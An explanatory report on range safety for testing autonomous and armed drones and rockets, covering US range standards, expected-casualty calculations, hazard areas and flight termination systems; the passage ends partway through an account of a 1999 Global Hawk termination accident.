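# Range safety in live tests of autonomous and armed systems

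## What a test range protects and how it judges risk

A test range is an area of land, sea or airspace that a military service or space agency controls for testing vehicles and weapons that may fail. Range safety is the work of protecting people and property from those failures. Ranges developed the practice for rockets and piloted aircraft, and now apply it to uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground robots that decide their own movements, some of which carry weapons.

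Even a test of an uncrewed aircraft involves many people. Suppose an aircraft takes off from a desert range with a rocket under one wing and software that picks its route. Its operators sit in a ground control station. A pilot in a chase aircraft follows to watch how it behaves, and air traffic controllers track it on radar. Range staff have patrolled the ground under the route, or watch it by video, to make sure nobody is there. Elsewhere on the range, guards and technicians who have no part in the test continue work that cannot stop. A highway and a town lie beyond the boundary, and the town's residents never agreed to the test.

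The range safety officer monitors the test and can stop it or end the flight. NASA's *Range Flight Safety Requirements* (2018) calls this person the flight safety officer, who can hold the operation, abort it or terminate the vehicle. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (standard 323-18, 2018) also requires safety monitors who can halt a test if somebody skips a control measure or the vehicle exceeds a safety limit. The US military test ranges and NASA use the Council to agree on common practice.

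Most hazards are mundane. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles Rationale and Methodology Supplement* (2001), a companion to an earlier edition of the standard, lists hazards based partly on accident data, including radio interference, ice, an empty fuel tank, a stuck control surface and an operator who enters the wrong barometer setting. The worst failures for the town are those that leave the aircraft flying. The radio link may drop while the aircraft is heading for the boundary, or the autopilot may fail in a way that keeps the aircraft flying until the fuel runs out.

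Autonomy makes it harder to predict where the vehicle will go. A remote pilot who sees a bad turn can correct it, but an operator supervising software must first work out whether the turn is bad or just unexpected. In 2001, the Range Commanders Council listed autonomous operation as a possible cause of a drone hitting terrain or another aircraft, and non-deterministic software (software that can react differently to the same inputs) as a possible cause of delayed control commands.

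A falling drone endangers the people underneath it, but one armed with a rocket also endangers anyone within the rocket's range, and the warhead would spread damage over far more ground than the airframe. When software also chooses the target, an error can send the weapon toward the wrong object, such as a truck with people in it.

### The question a range commander has to answer

The 2018 standard is meant to help a range commander answer the question "Is this vehicle safe to fly on my range?" The Range Commanders Council splits this question into five criteria, reasoning that checking a flight in several ways makes it less likely that everyone will miss the same hazard.

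1. The people who want to fly the drone have managed its hazards. They have listed the failures they can foresee, including software faults and single parts whose failure would bring the vehicle down, rated each for severity and likelihood, and put controls in place.
2. The flight stays over ground without people, or the expected number of casualties stays under a limit.
3. The route avoids property whose loss would be unacceptable, such as fuel farms, power plants, ammunition stores and satellite antennas.
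4. The range keeps other aircraft away from the drone, or makes up for the drone's limited ability to see and avoid them.
5. Where the flight depends on a safeguard to meet any of the other criteria, somebody has produced evidence that the safeguard works.

The standard covers experimental vehicles, which have no airworthiness certificate. It excludes small drones that fly under the ordinary rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator.

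It is also only advisory, and does not bind a range until that range writes it into its own regulations. "Must" in its text marks a requirement, but a range can substitute something equally safe or grant itself a waiver. The Department of Defense makes the range commander responsible for safe missions, and the commander accepts whatever risk remains, including risk above the criteria if operational requirements and national need warrant it. The commander has to understand the extra risk and record the decision in a formal waiver, "preferably in advance of the mission".

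The word "preferably" is a weakness, because the official who approves the exception is also responsible for getting missions done, and the paperwork can be completed after the flight. The criteria still help people judge a decision afterward. In its 2001 supplement, the Range Commanders Council described them as a standard for comparing a commander's actions with best practice and with what a reasonable person would have done. A commander who waives a limit leaves a record that an investigator can read later.

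The commander decides beforehand whether the test may happen and under what limits, and the range safety officer enforces those limits while the vehicle is moving.

### Containment and calculated risk

Containment means keeping a hazardous test inside an area where there are no people, or where those present are protected. A safety analyst confirms that the area is empty, using patrols, video or a fence, and then checks whether the vehicle could leave it. A drone with fuel for 50 miles could not leave if it were launched 100 miles from the nearest boundary. If a vehicle has enough fuel to reach the boundary, the analyst looks for failures that could carry it across, such as a lost link or a jammed control, and for safeguards that would stop it. A safeguard may be a software routine that flies the drone home when the link drops, or an independent flight termination system, which has to meet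 a separate reliability standard.

The alternative to containment is to let the vehicle fly where people are and show that the chance of hurting any of them is small enough. Containment requires a map, an empty area and a dependable way of stopping the vehicle at the edge. Calculating the risk requires a crash rate, and a prototype with thirty hours in the air does not have a reliable one. In 2001 the Range Commanders Council therefore described containment as the usual approach for flight tests, high-risk operations and any vehicle whose probability of failure nobody can predict.

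Ranges that test weapons and rockets should strive for complete containment, according to the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), standard 321-23. A commander may authorize a calculated risk only if the mission cannot go ahead otherwise. The Council notes that containment is also usually cheaper because it takes less data and analysis. It asks commanders to read "acceptable" risk as "tolerable" risk, so that no injury counts as routine.

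Drone tests have a third route. If the range cannot contain the hazard and has too little data to calculate it, the commander may rely on a qualitative judgment, provided there is a compelling need for the test.

### The limits

Standard 323-18 limits drones to fewer than one expected casualty per million flight hours. Expected casualties are the average number of serious injuries or deaths a test would cause if a range repeated it many times.

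The number comes from a comparison with piloted aircraft. When Congress authorized a missile range on the Atlantic coast in 1949, test flights were to be no more dangerous than ordinary airplanes passing overhead, according to the legislative record. The Range Commanders Council quantified this comparison in its 2001 supplement. Crashes of US Navy aircraft between 1980 and 1998 killed an average of 1.8 people outside the aircraft per million flight hours, so a limit of one looked reasonable. The average is rough because it includes deaths on a carrier deck as well as the 1998 Italian cable car accident, and a single disaster like that one changes it considerably. The number has stayed the same, but the limit is now stricter because the 2018 text counts serious injuries as well as deaths, while the 2001 limit counted only deaths.

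Rockets, artillery and missiles come under standard 321-23, which has limits per mission and per year.

| Limit in 321-23 | General public | People essential to the mission, and workers on neighboring tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one person becomes a casualty, per mission | 1 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Expected casualties, per mission | 100 in a million | 300 in a million |
| Expected casualties, per year | 3,000 in a million | 30,000 in a million |

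The figures in the right-hand column are higher because the mission's own staff accept the danger as part of the job, as people in other high-risk occupations do, while the public has no such choice. The yearly limit for the public allows 30 missions at the full per-mission limit.

A drone at its risk limit would have to fly for 100 hours to reach the expected casualties that 321-23 permits for one rocket launch. An armed drone seems to fall under both documents, with the aircraft under 323 and the rocket it fires under 321.

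The Range Commanders Council's 2018 criteria for drones, standard 323-18, appear to be still in force after eight years. The Council refers readers to them in its 2023 standard, 321-23, and both standards were on its public list on August 31, 2026, though without edition years. The last two digits of a document number give the year of the edition (Range Commanders Council, 2023).

### Working out expected casualties

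The simplest version of the calculation multiplies three numbers:

expected casualties per flight hour = crashes per flight hour × lethal area × people per unit of area

The lethal area is the patch of ground on which a crash would kill or seriously injure anyone present. A prototype might have a lethal area of 100 square meters, fly over ranchland with 5 people per square kilometer, and crash once in 1,000 flight hours, a rate in the 2001 supplement's worst probability class, "frequent". Its lethal area is 0.0001 square kilometers, which holds 0.0005 people on average. Multiplying by 0.001 crashes per hour gives 0.0000005 expected casualties per flight hour, or 5 in 10 million hours. The aircraft crashes very often by aviation standards, but its risk is half the limit, almost entirely because so few people are on the land below.

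If the same aircraft flies over a town with 2,000 people per square kilometer, the patch holds 0.2 people and the expected casualties rise to 200 per million flight hours, 200 times the limit. To meet the criterion there, the aircraft would have to crash less than once in 200,000 hours. Even one minute over the town in an hour otherwise spent over ranchland brings the average for that hour to nearly four times the limit. This is why the Range Commanders Council asks for a low average and also for routes that avoid towns, schools, hospitals and stadiums.

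A live warhead similarly raises the calculated risk. If a crash detonated it and injured anyone within an area of one hectare (10,000 square meters), the risk from the flight over the ranchland would be 50 times the limit.

The crash rate is usually the weakest input to the formula. For rocket launches, the Range Commanders Council acknowledges that the 90% confidence bounds on a computed risk can span several orders of magnitude. To allow for this, 321-23 lets a range skip the uncertainty analysis only if the estimate is below a third of the limit for total expected casualties. Above that, the range should do the analysis. The ranchland flight, at half its limit, would not qualify to skip it if a range applied this rule to drones.

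The formula also relies on simplifications. Census averages hide a school in the middle of a thinly settled tract, and aircraft crash more often near takeoff and landing than in cruise. People indoors have some shelter, so the formula overstates the risk from light aircraft. The assumption that fits armed autonomous systems worst is that the vehicle comes down at random. A weapon that has locked on to the wrong vehicle goes to where people are, so average population density is a poor guide to the risk.

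### Failures nobody has identified yet

These calculations cover only failures that somebody has thought of. In 323-18, the Range Commanders Council sets out a separate category, epistemic hazards, which exist because the people running the test do not yet know enough about the vehicle. An experimental aircraft with few flight hours may have undiscovered operating limits and untested emergency procedures. The test team has to allow for flight behavior it cannot predict.

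The team works backward from outcomes. Even if it cannot list every cause, it can list the bad outcomes, such as the aircraft leaving its area or coming down near the control station, and check whether a barrier guards against each one. Where a barrier is weak, the team can write a contingency plan, change or drop the test event, or ask the responsible authority to accept the risk of that outcome.

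Learned software, whose behavior comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote, makes this category bigger. Standard 323-18 has no criterion specific to learned software, so the argument has to rest on the general criteria. A hazard analysis examines how each part of a system might fail. A learned controller can do something dangerous even when every part is working, because the situation is unlike those in its training data, and there is no written rule that would have revealed the behavior on inspection.

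Retraining the software also makes a vehicle's flight history less useful, because the vehicle may then behave differently in conditions it had already flown through safely. The Council measures a system's maturity by test evidence and flight hours, but the standard has no rule for how many of the old hours should still count, so that is a judgment call.

Containment protects against these unknowns where a calculation cannot, because it works whatever causes the failure. In 321-23, the Range Commanders Council recommends keeping people out of the area or carrying a flight safety system even when the computed risk is low, because either one guards against underestimated probabilities and badly modeled failures. This protection depends on the barrier being independent of whatever failed, so a fly-home routine running on the same computer as a misbehaving autopilot is a poor barrier.

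Ranges therefore use several layers of safeguards. The first is closed airspace and cleared ground, so that nobody is there to be hurt if something fails. A flight termination system can end the flight, and a geofence marks the boundary in the vehicle's own navigation data. Run-time assurance monitors take over from a complex controller that is about to break a safety limit, and safety pilots do the same by hand. For armed systems, fire inhibits keep the weapon from firing, inert munitions remove the explosive, and surrogates replace the weapon. Boats, undersea vehicles and swarms need their own versions of these layers, because radio commands do not reach far under water and one officer cannot watch fifty aircraft.

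## Restricted airspace and ground hazard areas

To contain a test, a range has to control a block of airspace and the ground beneath it. Civil pilots also use the airspace, so the aviation authority has to set part of it aside for the range. The military often owns the ground, but the range still has to work out how much of it to clear.

### Kinds of airspace

Drone tests in the United States mostly use two types of the special-use airspace that the FAA sets aside for hazardous activities. In a restricted area, aircraft that are not part of the hazardous activity are either barred or controlled. The area has a floor and a ceiling. Camp Atterbury, a National Guard training site in Indiana, has restricted airspace up to 40,000 feet, according to MeriTalk's *Army Expands Drone Testing Initiative to Indiana National Guard Sites*. A warning area lies over the sea and begins three nautical miles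 from the coast. Much of this airspace is over international waters, where the United States cannot order other countries' aircraft to stay away, so the label alerts pilots to the danger without closing the airspace.

Inside either type of airspace, a range can assign a block to a single event, making it exclusive-use airspace. The restricted area keeps out passing private planes, and exclusive use also keeps out military jets on unrelated flights.

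In standard 323-18, the Range Commanders Council sets different conditions depending on who else may be in the air.

| Where the drone flies | Who else may be there | How the drone stays clear of them |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use, inside a restricted or warning area | Only aircraft taking part in the test | The range keeps everyone else out |
| Shared use, inside a restricted or warning area | Aircraft on other missions | Chase aircraft, radar, ground observers, bright colors or lights, agreed procedures |
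| Outside special-use airspace | Anyone, including airliners | The same measures, on a route the FAA has approved |

In every row, the drone has to stay inside a boundary. For flights outside special-use airspace, that boundary is the approved route and its altitude limits.

Sharing airspace is harder for a drone than for a piloted aircraft. Pilots are expected to look out for each other and steer clear, which the Council calls "see and avoid", but a drone's cameras may have a narrow view, and other pilots may not spot a small drone at all. Drones also respond more slowly to air traffic control because instructions go to an operator on the ground, who then has to send a command over the radio link. The Council suggests more planning with controllers beforehand to make up for the delay.

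### What exclusive use depends on

During a test, the drone must stay inside the restricted airspace and other aircraft must stay outside it. Everyone taking part must know the plan, and someone must have prepared for the possibility that the drone leaves or another aircraft enters.

The test team must keep the drone within the floor and ceiling of the airspace block as well as its sides. If the control link drops, the drone's return routine must also stay within the altitude limits. Controllers must be able to track the drone and reach its operators quickly. The Range Commanders Council's *User Guide for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operations on the National Ranges* (2019), written for people who bring drones to a range, adds that if controllers cannot track a drone that might leave the block, the team must verify other containment measures before flight, such as back-up links or a geofence.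 Small drones are hard to see on radar, so this situation is probably common.

To keep other aircraft out, the range publishes the boundaries of the block, activates it for the test and watches it on radar where it can. Some ranges have little or no radar coverage and rely on schedules and standard local procedures instead. This works for pilots who read the schedule, but a lost private pilot will not have read it, so the standard requires these ranges to recognize the risk they are taking.

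Participants need a briefing because some of them fly inside the closed airspace. A chase pilot who does not know that a drone climbs automatically after losing its link may be directly above it when it climbs.

The emergency plans should cover loss of the control link, loss of contact between operators and controllers, entry by an outsider, and loss of the drone's position data by the operators, the controllers, or both. If both lose it, nobody can tell whether the drone is still inside the boundary, and the range may have to warn traffic outside without knowing which way the drone went.

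The remaining emergency is undirected flight, in which neither an operator nor a pre-planned emergency routine is steering the drone. This definition fits a remotely piloted aircraft better than an autonomous one, which normally flies without an operator's direction. A team testing an autonomous drone therefore has to agree beforehand on what counts as undirected flight, such as leaving the assigned task or ignoring a command to hold. Otherwise the operators may respond late because they disagree about whether there is an emergency.

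### Drawing the hazard area on the ground

A ground hazard area is the land that a range clears because a vehicle, a weapon or debris could come down there. The Council's 323-18 calls only for hazard areas to be adequate for the risk and for the range to be able to watch the surface, so the shape depends on the range's own analysis. The basic method is to estimate how far the hazard could travel from each point where something might go wrong.

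A drone flying at 50 meters per second, 1,000 meters above the ground, covers 500 meters if its operators take 10 seconds to notice a failure and cut the engine. If it then drops without lift, it falls for about 14 seconds and travels another 700 meters, ignoring air resistance. Because the drone might have turned before anyone reacted, the range would clear at least 1.2 kilometers on each side of the route, plus a margin for wind and scattered debris. If the drone instead glides 10 meters forward for every meter it descends, the distance grows to 10.5 kilometers, so the size of the hazard area can depend more on how the drone comes down than on how fast it was flying.

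An unguided rocket leaves the launcher in a known direction, so its hazard area is a wedge that extends from the firing point to the rocket's maximum range. The wedge has some width because the aim may be off, the wind may push the rocket and fragments may fly sideways. Range staff also clear the ground behind the launcher because of the exhaust. For a rocket that can travel 8 kilometers and could stray 10 degrees to either side, the wedge covers about 11 square kilometers. Doubling the distance to 16 kilometers quadruples the area to about 45 square kilometers, because the wedge gets wider as it gets longer.

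A weapon that can steer in any direction has a circular hazard area instead of a wedge. With the same 8-kilometer reach, the circle covers 201 square kilometers, 18 times as much as the wedge. If a loitering munition, which flies around looking for a target before it dives, can stay up for half an hour at 100 kilometers per hour, it could come down anywhere within 50 kilometers, an area of about 7,900 square kilometers. The hazard area has to include everything the software could attack by mistake, even if its intended target is one old truck in the middle of the range.

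An armed drone's firing point moves with the drone. Suppose a drone patrols a square 10 kilometers on a side and carries a rocket that can travel 8 kilometers. If it might fire at any moment and in any direction, the test range has to clear the square and everything within 8 kilometers of it, or 621 square kilometers. The range can shrink this area a great deal by allowing the weapon to fire only from a set place and on a set bearing, provided something other than the drone's own software enforces the rule.

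### How much room ranges have

Real ranges vary greatly in size. The distances to the edge in the table below assume that each range is a circle of the same area and that the drone starts at the center, which overstates the distance to the nearest edge for every range.

| Range | Ground area | Distance to the edge | Time to the edge at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscatatuck, Indiana | 4 km² | 1.1 km | 40 seconds |
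| Camp Atterbury, Indiana | 138 km² | 6.6 km | 4 minutes |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | about 3,200 km² | 32 km | 19 minutes |
| Woomera, South Australia | about 122,000 km² | 197 km | 2 hours |

Dugway is the size of Rhode Island, according to TWZ's *Army Scales Back Barriers To Access Its Top Testing Ranges*, but it is still too small to contain the half-hour loitering munition by distance alone. Woomera is large enough, at almost the size of England, but cattle stations, mines and a highway lie inside it, so the Australian Defence Department has to keep people out of parts of it during tests.

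Airspace size alone can be a misleading guide to whether a range suits weapons tests. The East Oregonian's *Pendleton UAS Test Range to launch military drone operations courses* (2025) reports that the drone test range at Pendleton, Oregon, offers 14,000 square miles (36,000 square kilometers) of low-traffic airspace, more than ten times the area of Dugway. But that airspace still has some traffic, and the range does not control all the land below. It suits training flights with small drones better than tests of a weapon that might pick the wrong target.

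### Crossing between two restricted areas

The Navy tests aircraft on the Atlantic Test Ranges at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. The range's staff wanted to send drones from one area of restricted airspace to another through a corridor of ordinary airspace. A range can't keep other aircraft out of such a corridor, and it has much less room for error there. In a corridor 4 kilometers wide, a drone flying along the middle at 50 meters per second would cross the edge 40 seconds after turning sharply sideways. In that time an operator would have to notice the turn, decide that it was wrong and get a command through.

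A lost link is especially awkward outside special-use airspace, because a fly-home routine that takes the shortest way back could cross unapproved airspace. The Council therefore wants the routine to keep the drone on its assigned route there and to add no risk for other aircraft or people below.

GUARDIAN is the system built for this crossing. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D’Amico and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a tool for testing autonomous aircraft, in which an onboard computer takes control when the aircraft breaks a safety rule. The Atlantic Test Ranges wanted only the boundary function, running on the ground as an aid for the operator, to avoid installing another computer in the drone. The developers then demonstrated GUARDIAN on a flight from Webster Field, an airfield belonging to the station.

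This choice made GUARDIAN easier to use with different drones, but it left the last step to a person. The ground display cannot turn an aircraft, so it cannot help when a drone loses its link. Lutz and colleagues also acknowledge that the work shifted away from testing autonomy at this point. The demonstration is therefore evidence that the software can help an operator keep to a corridor, but it provides little evidence about containing a drone that chooses its own route.

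GUARDIAN, developed by engineers at the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), is now used mainly to avoid other aircraft. The current version tracks traffic with ground-based sensors and shows operators where each aircraft is heading, according to NAVAIR's *Guardian Ground Based Detect and Avoid System*. It covers a radius of 200 nautical miles and suggests a turn, climb or descent when a collision is imminent, as the U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy’s Unmanned Detect-and-Avoidance Tech Goes Operational* (2024) explains. Before GUARDIAN, only one drone at a time could fly over the Atlantic Test Ranges, which was safe but took up a lot of airspace.

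The older alternative was to escort the drone with a piloted plane. At one Air National Guard wing, a Civil Air Patrol plane had to accompany MQ-9 Reaper drones up to 18,000 feet and back down, until a ground-based radar system replaced it in 2019. The drones didn't need an escort above that altitude because controllers keep all aircraft apart there.

NAVAIR built GUARDIAN and certified it in 2023. The FAA, which is more independent, is still evaluating the system as a way to meet the see-and-avoid requirement, according to NAVAIR. A test drone still needs the FAA's approval to leave restricted airspace.

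### Opening the ranges to private companies

On August 7, 2026, the US Army opened five test sites to companies that develop drones, counter-drone equipment, long-range weapons and interceptor missiles with their own money. The sites are Dugway, National Guard camps in Michigan and Mississippi, a range in Morocco, and part of Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, according to the U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026). Companies need no government contract or earlier relationship with the government. They apply through a website, and an Army employee helps them find a site and a date. Companies had been waiting 12 to 18 months for a place, and the Army aims for 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Army opens ranges in US, Morocco to speed interceptor testing, development* (2026).

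Congress authorized contracts for private testing on military ranges in 1993, and companies including General Atomics and Facebook have tested at Yuma at their own expense, according to the U.S. Army. The Army used to rank test requests on a scale of one to five, with industry lowest, and Patrick Gaydon, the general in charge of testing, personally approved visits. TWZ reported in March 2026 that he had delegated that authority to testers and local commanders for defense-related work.

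Gaydon promised companies room to "fly, fail, fix, fly" at Dugway and Yuma, but the Army listed no safety conditions in its August notice. The conditions have to come from the rules that already govern the ranges. Under the Council's user guide, a range safety office can ask for the test plan, the operators' qualifications, and information on the vehicle's performance, accident history and reliability. It can also require an independent flight safety system on a drone that lacks a certified one.

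Section 4175 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires contracts for commercial testing to let the Secretary of Defense stop a test immediately after certifying in writing that it is, or would be, harmful to public health and safety, property or national security. Written certification would take too long to stop a drone that is 40 seconds from the range boundary, so the range safety officer's power to end a flight matters much more in practice.

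The law applies only to installations that the Department of Defense has designated as major test ranges, which include Dugway and Yuma. The National Guard camps and the Moroccan range are not on the list of member ranges in 323-18, and the Army's notice does not specify which safety standard applies there. Morocco deserves the closest look because the Army planned an overseas range partly to allow "more aggressive testing", according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Range Access Effort Draws More Than 120 Companies*.

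Gaydon said in November 2026 that faster access does not remove safety requirements, particularly for high-energy missiles, according to MeriTalk's *Army’s Permissive Test Ranges Aim to Speed Industry Testing and Fielding*. By then, 15 tests were complete and the average wait was 33 days. Much of the old delay was a matter of priority, so a short wait is not dangerous in itself. Covenant Industries, the first company to complete the process, flew its Anthem missile in Morocco after 13 days of preparation, but it had already fired the missile at an Army event in July, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Portal to Give Industry Test Range Access Within 30 Days*.

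The pressure falls on companies whose designs are not ready for a range. The Council's user guide urges them to involve the safety office early in planning, because adding a flight safety system later can require costly redesign, and 30 days is too short to redesign a missile. Such a company must wait unless the range finds another way to contain the test. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told reporters in August that the program was not meant for companies that were not quite ready. That restriction helps if the ranges are willing to turn those companies away.

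Some of the new tests also disable the equipment that containment usually relies on. At Camp Grayling in Michigan, the Army used 17 emitters to imitate enemy interference, so that companies could see how their drones performed with satellite navigation and radio links jammed. Such a test deliberately causes lost links and bad position data, perhaps in several drones at once. Its safeguards cannot depend on the jammed signals, so the range needs its own tracking and enough cleared ground for a drone that can no longer determine its position.

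## Flight termination systems

Closed airspace and cleared ground protect people only while the vehicle stays inside them. A flight termination system is independent equipment that ends the flight before the vehicle leaves that area, either automatically or on command from the ground. US ranges use the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as standard 319. It covers rockets, missiles and drones, but applies only when a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs such a system.

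Operators have less drastic ways than flight termination to bring down a malfunctioning drone. A return-to-base routine flies it home, but this requires a working engine, controls and navigation system. Termination must work even after any of these has failed, and under standard 319 it cannot be reversed once it starts.

A parachute can save a drone or end its flight. The Council lets a drone's owner choose whether to fit one to save the aircraft. If the range relies on the parachute to end the flight, it must allow for drift. A drone that descends at 6 meters per second from 1,000 meters takes nearly three minutes to land, and a wind of 10 meters per second carries it 1.7 kilometers in that time.

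A 1956 accident shows what can happen when nobody can end an uncrewed flight. On August 16, a Hellcat fighter that the US Navy had converted into a radio-controlled target took off from Point Mugu on the California coast. It stopped responding to its controls and flew toward Los Angeles. Range staff would now call this a fly-away, meaning an uncrewed vehicle leaves its area without command and nobody stops it. Two Air Force F-89 jet interceptors fired 208 unguided rockets at the Hellcat, and all of them missed. It ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert near Palmdale without hurting anyone, but the rockets started brush fires that burned about 1,000 acres (4 square kilometers).

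The Navy's only control over the Hellcat seems to have been the radio link that had failed. The Range Commanders Council now requires piloted aircraft converted into targets to have at least one way to terminate the flight that does not depend on the link used to fly them.

### From tracking to impact

Commanded termination, in which a person makes the decision, has five steps.

1. Tracking: radar or the vehicle's own position reports show the range where the vehicle is and how fast it is moving.
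2. Decision: the range safety officer compares the track with the limits for the test. Range staff control the console, and the company or program that owns the vehicle cannot activate the system without their approval.
3. Command: a ground transmitter sends the signal, usually at 421, 425 or 428 megahertz. It must arrive with about 16 times the power the receiver needs, over 95% of the directions around the vehicle, because a tumbling aircraft may point its antenna anywhere.
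4. Reception: a receiver on board accepts the command. It ignores a terminate command unless an arm command came first.
5. Action: the equipment stops the engine, moves the controls, opens a parachute or fires a charge.

How the system ends the flight depends on the vehicle. A drone can shut down its engine and set its control surfaces so that it cannot glide, which the Council says may be better than explosives. A liquid-propellant rocket can close its valves. Solid propellant keeps burning once lit, so a charge usually splits the motor casing to release the pressure. The charge has to break the propellant into pieces small enough to limit any explosion on the ground, without detonating it in the air.

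Standard 319 requires termination to disable every propulsion system that could reach a protected area, including one in the payload. Read literally, this covers a rocket under an armed drone's wing, so cutting the drone's engine is not enough if the rocket could still ignite and fly over the boundary. Terminating the drone does not stop a rocket it has already fired, so that rocket needs its own termination system or a hazard area big enough for its full range.

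Every step has to work. If each succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about 95% of the time. One step is a decision that a person makes under time pressure.

### Where the decision line goes

The officer can't wait until the vehicle reaches the boundary, because wreckage keeps moving forward as it falls. The decision line is the line inside the boundary at which the officer has to act. For a vehicle flying straight at the boundary, its distance from the boundary is:

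distance = speed × total delay + distance traveled while falling + wind drift

The table uses a wind of 10 meters per second and a total delay of 5 seconds, which includes the time to update the track, make the decision, send the command and carry it out. The speeds and heights are illustrative. The calculation ignores air resistance, so it overstates how far wreckage would travel.

| Vehicle | Travel during the delay | Travel while falling | Wind drift | Decision line to boundary |
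|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, 30 m/s at 120 m | 150 m | 150 m | 50 m | 350 m |
| Jet target drone, 250 m/s at 1,000 m | 1,250 m | 3,570 m | 140 m | 5 km |
| Missile, 700 m/s at 5,000 m | 3,500 m | 22,350 m | 320 m | 26 km |

On a range 20 kilometers wide, the jet target could use only the middle 10 kilometers. Halving the delay would move each termination line outward by only about 600 meters, while flying at an altitude of 250 meters instead of 1,000 would move it by nearly 2 kilometers. These figures assume that the aircraft falls after termination. If it can still glide, the line has to be much farther inside the range boundary, which is why the Range Commanders Council wants a terminated drone to be unable to glide.

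A fixed line is especially useful for autonomous vehicles because the officer can end the flight there without working out whether an unexpected turn is a fault. But the range will sometimes destroy a healthy vehicle that was about to turn back.

Some tests deliberately send the vehicle toward people. On November 16, 2013, a target drone malfunctioned and hit the cruiser USS Chancellorsville off southern California while the ship was tracking it by radar in an exercise. Two sailors had minor burns. In a test like this the protected place is the ship, so the decision line is a ring around it. A target flying at 250 meters per second, 100 meters above the sea, would need a ring with a radius of about 2.4 kilometers if the delay were 5 seconds, and would cover that distance in less than 10 seconds.

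The collision alone does not show whether somebody sent a termination command late, sent one that had no effect, or never sent one. In each case, once the drone was inside the ring, a command could no longer reliably keep the wreckage off the ship. A range can gain time by aiming the target to pass beside the ship, so that a drone that stops responding and keeps its heading will miss, although this makes the exercise a little less like a real attack.

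### Showing that the system will work

Standard 319 sets a minimum reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence, so the evidence should leave no more than a 5% chance of accepting a system that fails more than once in 1,000 uses.

Suppose a team tried to show this by trials alone. If the true reliability is R, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. The team needs enough trials for a system with a reliability of only 0.999 to have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

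0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

Demonstrating 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 trials if one fails. Fifty trials without a failure, already a lot for a system that destroys the vehicle, would demonstrate a reliability of only at least about 94% at the same confidence.

No drone program can afford this, so the Council treats the requirement as met if the system follows the design rules, its components pass their tests, and the whole system passes checks before flight. The team also has to use the failure rates of the parts to predict the system's reliability over at least 150% of the planned flight time. For this prediction, the standard refers to a 1991 military handbook on electronic parts.

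The component tests are harsher than the flight. In the standard's default tests, a part must survive shocks twice as strong as the worst the team expects, and vibration for at least three times the length of the flight. Electronic components must also withstand short circuits lasting five minutes. These tests are good at revealing weak designs and bad workmanship, but they can't reveal mistakes in the team's prediction of flight conditions. The team can check that prediction against flight measurements later.

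Redundancy supplies most of the remaining reliability. The system must still work after any single failure, so the standard design has two sets of equipment with separate batteries, cables and connectors, mounted apart so that one impact does not destroy both. If the two sets fail independently, each needs a reliability of only about 97%, because 0.032 × 0.032 is about 0.001. Showing 97% takes 99 trials without a failure. The calculation does not hold for faults that disable both sets, such as the same software error in each. One such fault per 1,000 flights would use up the whole allowance.

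The 0.999 figure is therefore based more on engineering rules and assumptions about independence than on observed successes. It also covers only the equipment, excluding the chance that the officer misreads the track or hesitates, for which ranges have no comparable number.

For some rockets the FAA accepts less. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft published for comment, concerns commercial space launch and reentry vehicles and does not apply to drones. It sets the reliability by how many casualties a failure would cause on average if it happened:

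| Average casualties if the failure happens | Flight safety system needed |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 in 1,000 | None required |
| Between 1 and 10 in 1,000 | At least 0.900 reliability at 95% confidence |
| More than 10 in 1,000 | A highly reliable system |

Showing a reliability of 0.900 would take only 29 trials without a failure. That reliability can be enough because the termination system is only one factor in the risk. If a rocket goes wrong on 1 flight in 50, the termination system then fails 1 time in 10, and the resulting crash causes an average of 0.01 casualties, the expected total is 20 casualties per million flights, well under the limit of 100 per million. This calculation leaves out the risk from debris when termination works. It also depends on a good estimate of casualties per crash, which is hard to get for a weapon that can steer toward people.

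### What standard 319 asks of drones

Drones must have two ways of ending a flight, and the Council allows the ordinary control link to be one of them. The details depend on how the drone flies.

- If a drone has no autopilot, losing the control link must make it unstable, so that it falls inside the hazard area.
- If a remotely piloted drone has an autopilot, it needs a separate termination receiver, and its control link must also be able to end the flight. The separate receiver takes priority, and the control link must be unable to override it.
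- If the drone flies itself, it needs a radio link used only for termination. Losing that link must leave the drone in a condition that keeps it inside the hazard area.

The rule for self-flying drones matters most for learned software. A termination command sent through the computer that chooses the route could fail with it. A separate receiver connected to the engine and controls does not depend on that computer. The Council may approve less physical redundancy for small vehicles case by case, and very small drones may instead carry a simple device that cuts their power at a stored boundary.

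Under the default text of standard 319, the final report on a flight termination system is due at least four months before the first flight, whereas the Army aims to get private companies onto its ranges in 30 days. Approval on one range does not carry over to another that had no part in it.

### Ending a healthy flight

A termination system can also fail by activating when it shouldn't. The US Air Force lost a Global Hawk, a large jet drone for high-altitude surveillance, this way on March 29, 1999. The drone crashed on a test range about 20 minutes into its flight and caused no injuries or property damage on the ground, according to an Air Force release issued the next day (Baker 1999, *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards*).

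A Global Hawk drone that had no fault received arm and destruct commands from a range that had no part in its flight, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999). Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that a team more than 100 miles away was testing the termination command while preparing for another Global Hawk test. The drone shut down its engine, erased its classified data, and set its controls for a spiral.

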